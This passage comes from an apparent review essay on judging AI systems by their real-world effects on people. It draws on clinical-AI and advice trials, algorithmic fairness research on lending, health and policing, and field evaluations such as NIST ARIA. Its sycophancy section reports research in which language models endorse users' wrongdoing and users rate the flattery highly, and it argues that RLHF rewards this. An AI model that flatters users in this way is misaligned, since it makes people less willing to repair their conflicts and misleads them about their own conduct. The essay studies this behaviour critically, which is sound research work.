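These raw figures slightly favour the control group, yet the researchers' adjusted result points the other way. It is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of failure in the two groups:

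$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

Here $p_1$ is the failure rate with the tool and $p_0$ the rate without it. A ratio below 1 means the failure rate was lower with the tool. The unadjusted ratio is about 1.08. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, it was 0.77, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups attended different clinics. The trial randomised clinicians, not patients, and they were spread unevenly. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23 per cent of the patients in the AI group but only 9 per cent of the control group. Another, Pipeline, supplied 2 per cent and 13 per cent. If treatment fails more often at clinics where the AI group was larger, the tool will look worse than it is. Invented numbers for two clinics show how this can happen:

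| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The tool reduces failures at both clinics, but it looks harmful in the combined figures because most of its patients attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic gives a fairer estimate because it compares patients within the same clinic.

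The adjusted estimate is still not good evidence that patients benefited, because its interval includes 1. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so they were bound to agree to some extent.

Since treatment rarely failed in either group, the trial could only have detected a large effect reliably. The researchers had planned for a fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

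$$n = D \times \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. $D$, which the trial's planners set at 1.5, allows for patients of the same clinician tending to have similar results. Because the difference in the denominator is squared, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. If the true odds ratio were 0.77 and the failure rate without the tool were 2 per cent, a trial would need about 40,000 patients in total, around four times as many as this one had. For hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer still, the researchers estimated from simulations that a trial would need more than 100,000.

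In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says the result was weak partly because many primary care patients would recover anyway, so better clinical reasoning can change only a few of their outcomes. Penda's care was also fairly good to begin with, and clinicians without the tool may have picked up habits from colleagues who had it.

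Clinicians again did not fully use the advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 49.4 per cent as definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4 per cent as mostly so and 4.2 per cent as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 19.5 per cent of these cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The panel thought the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were justified only 28.4 per cent of the time.

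Someone who graded only the alerts would therefore have rated the tool highly, while someone who looked only at treatment failures might have called it useless. Both would have missed that clinicians did not use much of its good advice, a problem a health service can address.

The tool did save a little money. Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group, while running the model cost about $0.04. But the researchers did this analysis after the trial, and it leaves out the cost of building and supporting the tool.

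### When people follow advice and feel no better

People do seem to act on personal advice from AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice. Among people whose advice the researchers' automatic grader rated as high-stakes, more than 60 per cent said they had followed it.

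The advice was good by output-level standards. A filter checked every message before participants saw it, and the researchers found that only 0.09 per cent of the model's messages were potentially harmful. In a separate study, *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the top-voted replies on Reddit, on criteria including effectiveness and warmth.

Well-being did not improve accordingly. Luettgau and colleagues combined several questionnaires on mood, health and satisfaction into one score. People who had discussed a personal matter scored slightly lower than the control group immediately after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Between 6 and 8 per cent of people in each group developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above the clinical threshold, so the average did not seem to hide extra harm among those who received personal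 advice.

People who received advice based on their personal information followed it slightly more often (77.7 against 73.6 per cent) and reported slightly higher well-being at follow-up than those who received general advice. They still did no better than people who had chatted about hobbies.

Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so it did not test whether talking to one is better than not talking to one. It showed only that personal advice added no measurable benefit to a pleasant conversation. A broad well-being score could miss a specific benefit, such as less back pain, but the researchers also asked people directly whether the advice they had followed made them feel better, and the two groups gave similar answers. All of these results were self-reported and followed a single conversation.

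People who followed the advice did report larger gains in well-being than people who ignored it, but the same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. The difference probably arose because motivated people both act on suggestions and feel better, not because the advice worked. A company that surveyed only the users who took its chatbot's advice would therefore overestimate how much the advice helped.

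There is also some evidence that people do not accept everything a chatbot tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. This result is reassuring about bad arguments, but it does not address sensible advice that makes no difference.

In Bean and colleagues' study, much of the useful information never reached the user's final decision, whereas here people received reasonable advice and acted on it. Grading the transcripts would not have revealed that their lives were no better for it. Such a model would meet an outcome-level target of doing no harm, but not one of leaving people better off.

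### Answers that people prefer and that make them behave worse

Sycophancy is a harder case for anyone who relies on users to judge outputs. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with humans on thousands of requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done 49 per cent more often than humans did. They also sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases in which a Reddit forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

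Cheng and colleagues measured the effects in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Those whose model endorsed their behaviour rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict, and the effects were larger.

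The participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live conversations, they also trusted the flattering model more and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. In a third experiment, added after an earlier version of the research (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its flattery influenced them just as much.

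RLHF trains models on judgements much like these quality ratings, so flattery can raise a model's score while making its users worse at resolving their conflicts. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use this work and the well-being trial to argue that approval of the next reply is an incomplete training objective, though training on later outcomes has its own difficulties.

An output-level target might also deal with sycophancy, because the fault is visible in the text. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, and a careful grader could check for that. The output-level standard that failed was whether users liked the answer. The experiments are still valuable because they give developers a reason to replace that standard and make the harm foreseeable.

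The evidence has important limits. The experiments had no neutral model for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They measured the gap between flattery and criticism, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some people may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation, not whether anyone made up with a friend. *Tailored to you* cites later research in which repeated exposure to flattering models affected people's satisfaction with their social lives, which is closer to an outcome.

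### Trials in which people did better

Outcomes have improved in some trials. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang et al., 2024) tested a language model that suggested to human tutors what to say to a struggling pupil. The trial involved about 900 tutors and 1,800 school pupils in the United States. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of lower-rated tutors.

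As in Kenya, the model advised a professional rather than the person being helped. But a tutor can try a suggestion and see right away whether the pupil understands, and a short test at the end of the lesson measures the result. Success and failure are both common in such tests, so a trial can detect a modest effect with far fewer people than it would need if the outcome were an event that happens to one patient in fifty.

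Mental health trials have also reported gains. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Symptoms fell more among those who used it than among those on a waiting list. This result is more encouraging than the one for general advice from GPT-4o, but it relied on a weaker comparison. The waiting list offered no conversation, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the therapy from that of having something to talk to.

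*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial with students at several institutions who were not necessarily ill. Compared with the control group, students who had the AI tool became slightly less lonely and felt a slightly stronger sense of belonging. The effects were statistically significant but tiny, at 0.03 to 0.04 on a standardised scale where 0.1 is conventionally considered small. Effects this small could still be worthwhile if a tool is cheap and reaches many people, though a single student would be unlikely to notice them.

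The choice of comparison can decide whether a tool looks successful. *Bloom* (2025) tested an exercise-coaching app with and without a language model. People with the language model raised their activity by 334 MET-minutes from a starting point of 415, while people without it raised theirs by 346. MET-minutes multiply time spent exercising by how strenuous the exercise is. Without the second group for comparison, the first group's increase would look like a clear success for the AI coach.

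## What did the debate over fair algorithms learn about outputs and effects?

Computer scientists who study fairness were arguing about outputs and effects several years before chatbots became common. The systems they studied predict things about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a defendant will turn up in court, and a bank or judge then acts on the prediction. Much of the early work set targets for a system's outputs, usually a formula that its decisions had to satisfy. Later work showed that a system could satisfy the formula and still harm the group it was meant to protect.

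### Two output-level criteria and why they conflict

Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, require a bank to lend to the same share of each group. Equal error rates require it to make mistakes equally often in each group. The bank can make a mistake by refusing someone who would have repaid or by lending to someone who defaults.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans. In both groups, the bank's system approves 80 per cent of the people who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would default. Its error rates are therefore equal, but more people in group B would repay:

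| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 30 | 60 |
| Loans to people who repay | 24 | 48 |
| Loans to people who default | 14 | 8 |
| Selection rate | 38% | 56% |
| Share of borrowers who repay | 63% | 86% |

To see why the selection rates differ, let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who would repay. Let $t$ be the share of repayers whom the system approves and $f$ the share of defaulters whom it approves. The group's selection rate is $pt + (1-p)f$. If $t$ and $f$ are the same for both groups, the gap between their selection rates is

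$$s_B - s_A = (p_B - p_A)(t - f)$$

Here the gap is $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$, or 18 percentage points. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if $t = f$. When $t = f$, the system approves good and bad borrowers equally often, so it is no better than chance at telling them apart.

The last row of the table shows another conflict. Approval is a much better sign of repayment in group B than in group A, which some people would also call unfair. A perfect predictor would solve this problem, because everyone it approved would repay, but it would still approve twice as many people in group B as in group A.

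*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) mentions the best-known dispute of this kind, over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica showed that the tool's error rates differed by race. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that its predictions were equally accurate for each group. Both claims can be true when base rates differ, so the mathematics could not settle the argument.

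Even choosing between output-level criteria requires some knowledge of effects, and knowing what each mistake does to people might settle the choice. A screening tool that wrongly passes a job applicant leads to an unnecessary interview, while one that wrongly rejects an applicant ends their chance of getting the job. In a criminal court, wrongly labelling someone as dangerous can keep them locked up.

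### What happens when a judge uses the score

Selbst and colleagues go further and object to calling a model fair without examining the setting where it is used. They argue that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, so applying the words to a tool on its own is a category error.

Their main example is a score used to advise judges on whether to release defendants before trial. Its developer might guarantee that racial disparities will stay below some limit if courts use the recommended thresholds. But the guarantee covers only the recommendations, and judges make the decisions. Suppose the tool recommends release for 60 per cent of both Black and white defendants. If judges accept that advice for 95 per cent of the white defendants and 75 per cent of the Black defendants, and never release anyone against it, they will release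 57 per cent of white defendants and 45 per cent of Black defendants, even though the tool satisfies equal selection rates.

Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap and describe four others. A tool may be fair in one court and unfair in the next because local concerns differ. A formula may leave out parts of fairness that people settle through procedure or politics. The tool may change the institution that uses it. For example, a score for dangerousness may lead courts to care less about rehabilitation. And a team that starts with a technology may never ask whether anyone should build it.

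In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied what judges did with such scores. Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Using data on more than a million criminal cases, she found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people, and that the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose. She found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for regional trends. Supporters had expected far fewer people in jail, and critics had expected wider racial gaps. An audit of the scores alone would have been a poor way to predict either effect. As with the clinical alerts in Nairobi, the effects depended heavily on whether professionals followed the advice.

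"Category error" is still too strong. If a tool gives Black defendants higher scores than otherwise identical white defendants, it is a bad tool in any court, and testers can detect the bias without studying judges. Selbst and colleagues also accept that nobody can model everything around a tool. They suggest modeling at least one social element, such as the judge's decision, alongside the technical ones, and stating which parts a guarantee covers.

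### How equal lending can hurt borrowers

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what fairness criteria do to people after the decision. In their model, a loan raises a borrower's credit score by $c_+$ points if they repay it and lowers it by $c_-$ points if they default. For a borrower who repays with probability $\rho$, the expected change is

$$\Delta = \rho\, c_+ - (1 - \rho)\, c_-$$

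Setting this to zero gives the break-even probability:

$$\rho^* = \frac{c_-}{c_+ + c_-}$$

In the simulation, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, so the break-even probability of repayment is $150/225$, or two thirds. A borrower with a 90 per cent chance of repaying gains 52.5 points on average, while one with a 40 per cent chance loses 60.

The bank also has a break-even point, measured in money. It earns only interest from a borrower who repays and can lose the whole loan to one who defaults. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it needs a repayment probability of at least 80 per cent to break even. It therefore turns away people whose chance of repaying is between 67 and 80 per cent, even though a loan would raise their scores on average. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank is always more cautious than the borrower's interests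 require. From this they prove that a bank free to maximise its profit never lowers a group's average score.

An equal-selection rule can override that caution. In a hypothetical disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 70 per cent chance and 60 have a 40 per cent chance. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay, and the scores of people without loans stay the same.

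| Loans per 100 people | Average change in the group's credit score |
|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 |
| 40 | +12 |
| 60 | 0 |
| 70 | −6 |

Without regulation, the bank makes 20 loans to the disadvantaged group. Suppose it would lend to 70 per cent of a much larger and richer group, and a regulator requires equal selection rates. Most of the bank's profit comes from the larger group, so it sets a common rate close to 70 per cent rather than lend less to that group. The disadvantaged group then gets more than three times as many loans and its average score falls, although a smaller increase, to 40 loans, would have helped.

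Liu and colleagues ran the simulation on 301,536 real credit scores from 2003, with a population that was 18 per cent Black and 82 per cent white. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal selection lowered the Black group's average score. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously to everyone that even the equalised rate was too low to reduce that average.

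They also tested equality of opportunity, a rule that requires only that the same share of people who would repay get loans in each group. It caused no such decline in either simulation, but they show that it could in other populations. It can even make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule.

All these outcomes are simulated, and they depend on the chosen numbers. If a default lowered a borrower's credit score by only 75 points, the break-even probability of repayment would be one half, and many more loans would help borrowers. In the model, a refusal also does no harm, although someone who can't borrow for a car may lose a job. If the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, it lends them too little, so a rule that forces it to lend more is more likely to help.

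Liu and colleagues suggest instead maximising the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a cap on the bank's lost profit. In the example above, the bank would make 40 loans if the cap allowed. This target is based on expected outcomes, because it judges a loan by the borrower's chances when the bank makes it. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) later built a learning algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a solution with an unfair delayed impact below a limit set by its user. With enough data, and under mild assumptions, the algorithm also finds a fair solution if one exists.

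### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

An accurate system can also cause harm if its developers chose the wrong thing to predict. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to select patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes were for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

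Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that this choice disadvantaged Black patients. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spends less on a Black patient than on an equally ill white patient. The algorithm learned this pattern and gave the Black patient a lower score.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically selected patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. In the simulation, this raised the Black share of those selected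 from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The algorithm was good at the task its developers had set. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that it predicted costs equally well for both groups, so an auditor who compared its predictions with actual costs would have passed it.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mix of costs and chronic conditions. This version reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* puts the reduction at 84 per cent.

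This was a large improvement, but neither the old prediction nor the new one estimated how much the programme would help. Obermeyer and colleagues note that finding the patients who would benefit most is a hard causal problem, which health systems avoid by assuming that the sickest benefit most. That assumption is a reasonable first guess, but some very sick patients have conditions that an extra nurse can do little about, and some moderately sick ones may only need someone to sort out their medication. To find out who benefits most, a health system would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme.

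### Predictions that create their own evidence

Checking predictions against later outcomes can also mislead if the predictions affect what people observe. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) treats delayed impact in lending as a case of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. Predictive policing has a related problem, because a prediction determines where officers look for crime and therefore where they find it.

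*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a single officer who visits one of two areas each day. It represents the system's records as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each area. Each morning the system draws a ball and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, the system puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour, which makes future visits to that area more likely.

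Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to area A and 11 per cent of visits to area B. A sensible system would send about 52 per cent of patrols to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share instead tends towards 100 per cent. In a simplified version, each round of patrols follows the crimes discovered in the previous round, so the ratio of patrols in B to patrols in A grows by a factor of 1.1 every time. Starting from an equal split, B gets more than 99 per cent of patrols after 50 rounds.

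If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split is random, and the starting records influence which splits are likely. The system never detects that the areas are alike. Crime reports from residents weaken the loop, because they arrive regardless of where the police are, but they do not remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the data by discarding more of the discoveries from areas where the system was already likely to send police.

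Their result comes from a very simple model, in which criminals don't move elsewhere and no police chief notices that half the city has no patrols. But Lum and Isaac had earlier simulated the use of PredPol, a commercial system, on drug crime in Oakland, and it also repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods. In both cases the system's records would seem to confirm its predictions, because the police kept finding crime where it sent them.

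### The case for judging decisions by their consequences

Some researchers concluded that decision-makers should stop trying to equalise rates across groups and consider consequences directly. They argued partly that error rates are weak evidence of whether a decision rule is fair. A bank might lend to anyone with at least an 80 per cent chance of repaying, whatever their group. If most eventual repayers in one group have a 95 per cent chance and most in another have about 78 per cent, the bank will refuse a much larger share of the eventual repayers in the second group, although it held everyone to the same standard.

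*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality. Error rates depend on everyone in a group, including people far from the cut-off, whereas the usual test in law and economics is whether people at the cut-off face the same standard. Part of the gap may still be the bank's fault. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers have less infra-marginality, so better data might show that some of the people at 78 per cent are safe borrowers.

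In *Learning to Be Fair* (2021), Chohlas-Wood and colleagues set out a way of choosing policies by their consequences. They imagine a government that pays for rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and face a penalty. If one group lives further from the court, its rides cost more. Suppose the budget is $2,400, a ride costs $10 for people who live nearby and $30 for people who live far away, and every five rides lead to one extra court appearance:

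| Rule | Extra appearances, living nearby | Extra appearances, living far away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most appearances for the money | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Equal spending | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Equal numbers of rides | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The cheapest policy gives nothing to people who live far away, while equal spending sounds fair but leads to 16 more missed hearings. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues would ask the programme's stakeholders how they want to balance these results, then search for the policy that best fits their answer. This approach is consequentialist, but it doesn't require anyone to care only about totals.

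One difficulty is that institutions see outcomes only for some people. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a court can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Hiring systems likewise get feedback only on the people an employer hires, as Ensign and colleagues point out. Institutions could collect the missing data through experiments, such as lending to a few applicants they would normally refuse. But if Liu and colleagues' assumptions are roughly right, some of those loans would lower the borrowers' credit scores.

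A forecast of consequences also needs a causal model, and people disagree about which one is right. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, favour causal models but warn that data alone usually can't identify the correct one. In their example, a country's work visa records might fit two models equally well, one in which an applicant's religion affects the decision and one in which it doesn't. Researchers need experiments and knowledge of the setting to tell the two apart.

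This is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts, but it doesn't favour output-level criteria as much as it seems to. A regulator who imposes equal selection to help a disadvantaged group also makes a causal assumption, that more loans will help, but leaves it unstated, so nobody can check it.

A deeper objection is that people have a claim to equal treatment regardless of the totals. Selbst and colleagues note that anti-discrimination law is mainly about procedure. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, though the outcome is the same. Liu and colleagues' alternative faces this objection too, because it may set different cut-offs for different groups. Two applicants with the same chance of repaying could get different decisions.

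Consequentialists can reply that unequal treatment is itself a bad consequence. Counting it would make them more reluctant to treat people unequally, but a large enough benefit to others would still outweigh the applicant's complaint. This won't satisfy anyone who thinks the applicant has a right to equal treatment. It seems better to let such rights rule out some policies, and use consequences to choose among the rest.

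### From loan decisions to language models

Fairness criteria become harder to apply when a system has no single task. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that no general-purpose language model can meet these criteria. A bank can calculate selection rates because it has a list of applicants and makes the same kind of decision about each. A language model drafts emails, answers medical questions and summarises CVs for many different populations, so it is unclear whose rates to compare.

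Deleting sensitive information doesn't work either, because models can guess a writer's age, location and gender from ordinary text. The same information can also be irrelevant in one task and essential in another. A lender shouldn't use an applicant's gender, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient could be pregnant.

Developers also combine models, and two systems that are fair separately may be unfair together. Suppose an employer scores applicants with one model for maths and another for writing, and each model passes half of group A and half of group B. The employer interviews only people who pass both. If the two skills are unrelated in group A, but the same people do well at both in group B, then a quarter of group A gets an interview, compared with half of group B.

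Despite its title, the paper does not formally prove impossibility, and Anthis and colleagues say they did not develop their claims mathematically. Their arguments are strongest against certifying a model as fair in every use. These arguments do not rule out testing one product with known users, and Anthis and colleagues recommend such tests, with developers sharing data on how people use their models.

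Developers have often used general bias benchmarks instead. WinoBias, for example, tests whether a model assumes that "he" refers to the doctor and "she" to the secretary in an ambiguous sentence. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model relies on stereotypes when the text does not contain the answer. Anthis and colleagues accept that these tests capture real associations, but argue that a good score does not make a model fair.

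In *Bias in Language Models* (2024), Lum, Anthis and colleagues checked whether standard tests predict bias in more realistic tasks. They took three common measures of bias about gender and occupations, and built matching measures for bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. The standard scores had no significant correlation with the realistic ones. A developer using the standard tests would have done no better than chance at picking the least biased model for the realistic tasks.

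The study covered one kind of bias in models that are now old, so newer tests might do better. It also compared outputs only with other outputs, and didn't measure whether a child who heard the stories formed different ideas about who can be a doctor. It therefore shows that these benchmarks can fail even when effects on people are left out.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that small changes to a test can alter a model's apparent idea of fairness. The researchers gave language models puzzles about dividing treasure that 150 people had already answered. Some questions asked whether a share was acceptable, while others offered a swap with another pirate. The written reasoning of three models showed that the criterion they applied depended mainly on which question they got, except when nobody had reason to envy anyone else's share. More capable models did not match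 human answers more closely. GPT-5.6-Terra agreed with the corresponding person 61 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for Phi-4, a much smaller model. Judgements about imaginary treasure are weak evidence of how the models would treat real users, but these results are another reason not to rely on one style of question.

### Which lessons apply to alignment

The lending results apply most directly when an organisation uses a language model to make decisions about people, such as ranking job applicants. The employer can count the applicants it selects and follow what happens to them, much as a bank can with borrowers.

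For a chatbot that gives advice, the closest equivalent to an equal-selection rule is a rule meant to protect users, such as recommending a doctor whenever someone mentions a symptom. Its effects may follow a curve like the one for loans. A few more referrals would catch serious illnesses, but if the chatbot recommended a doctor for every cough, users, including the man with the sudden headache, might start ignoring the advice. Developers can't tell where they are on the curve by checking whether the model follows the rule.

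Like the health algorithm, RLHF relies on a convenient proxy. Costs usually rose with illness, and raters' approval usually rises with the quality of an answer. In both cases, a system can predict the proxy very well and still fail the people for whom it is a poor measure of illness or quality. Replacing the proxy with reports from users risks a problem like the policing model's, because a developer hears mostly from people who keep using the product, and the product's earlier answers influence who those people are.

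We can learn less about alignment from the conflict between fairness criteria. It arises because people want several rates to be equal across groups with different base rates, and many alignment targets involve no such comparison. Großmann uses a different part of the fairness literature to argue that alignment targets are contested. Researchers who removed gender stereotypes from a language system's word associations broke the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". This shows that someone has to decide which associations are harmful, but once researchers publish that decision, others can test whether a system complies with it.

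Advice is also harder to model than lending. A loan ends in repayment or default, and the bank records which. There is no agreed outcome to record for a conversation about whether to leave a job. A bank's refusal is also final for that application, whereas a chatbot's user can ignore the answer or ask someone else, so outcomes depend more on what the user does.

People still have a claim to equal treatment despite these differences. Suppose a chatbot gives shorter and less careful answers to people who write in a particular dialect, but those people do as well as everyone else because they look things up elsewhere. If alignment were defined purely by how well people end up, the difference in answers would not count as a fault, but those users would still have a fair complaint about it.

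## How can outcomes be measured before and after release?

An outcome-level target is of little use unless someone can find out what happened to the people who used a model. Finding this out is part of sociotechnical evaluation, which examines the people and institutions around a model as well as the model itself. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides this evaluation into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact.

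Misinformation, for example, can be evaluated at three layers, which are capability, human interaction and systemic impact. At the capability layer, testers count how often a model states falsehoods. A falsehood that nobody believes does little harm, so at the human interaction layer they check whether the output actually deceives people. At the systemic impact layer, researchers look for changes across a society, such as a fall in trust in the news as synthetic content spreads. Only the second and third layers measure outcomes, because capability tests check outputs alone.

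Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found that few tested anything beyond capability. They suggest that developers be mainly responsible for testing capability, application builders for testing with users, and governments and other outsiders for evaluating systemic impact. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) have since identified the gaps in what developers and outsiders each evaluate.

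### Judging a machine where people will use it

The layers draw on safety engineering, which has long assessed machines in the setting where they are used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can use. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, who need a reliable way to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

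Engineers in many industries write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. But a car industry standard allows them to analyse a component without knowing where it will go. One researcher advised on such a component, an electric motor that might drive a single wheel or a whole axle. Covering every possible arrangement turned out to be harder than analysing an actual design.

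A language model has too many possible uses for any developer to write one safety case covering them all. A health service that wants a chatbot to sort urgent cases from minor ones could write a safety case for that use. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that developers start with hypothetical high-risk uses and then monitor how people actually use the model.

### Field tests at the US standards agency

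The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to build such a system in a programme called ARIA. Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three kinds of test. Model testing uses a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules, and in field testing, people use it as they normally would.

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for riskier ones. An application that had to discuss a television series without spoilers, for instance, stood in for one that had to protect private or dangerous information. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications, where 0 is the lowest risk and 10 the highest:

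| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The rows can't be compared with one another because each combines a different application and task. Within rows, the trip planner and television guide looked safer with the fixed prompts than in the field test, while the meal planner looked riskier. That may be because the meal planner's fixed prompts were for Fourth of July hamburgers to suit a vegetarian, a coeliac patient and someone who wanted the food as raw as possible, while field testers described their own diets. The field scores include testers' opinions, but the pattern is the same with only the expert annotators' scores.

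Even the field test did not measure outcomes. Testers rated how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but they filled out the questionnaire right after the task, too early to show whether they cooked it or whether it made anyone ill. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* leaves broader effects, such as those on the workforce, for a possible later expansion.

In August 2026 NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own tests of real-world impact. In September it published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. These add to the methods for testing people and models together, but most safety evaluations still don't use such methods. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes them as largely testing isolated prompts and responses. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) says that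 scores on safety benchmarks often rise just because models become more capable, and proposes measuring what harmful tasks a person and a model can accomplish together.

### Can a model's test scores predict how a product behaves?

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that tests of a model alone cannot measure the outcomes of its use. They imagine two clinical systems built on the same model, where only one system must collect the patient's history. Any test of the model would give both systems the same score. Statisticians would say that deployed behaviour is not identifiable from the model.

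This reasoning is sound, though a score can be good evidence about a product without being conclusive. Vishwarupe and colleagues also claim that evidence from one level gives an upper bound for claims about the levels above it, which is wrong if it means that a product can do no better than its model. Collecting a patient's history should make a product's advice better than the model's alone, and NIST's meal planner did better with real users than on the fixed prompts.

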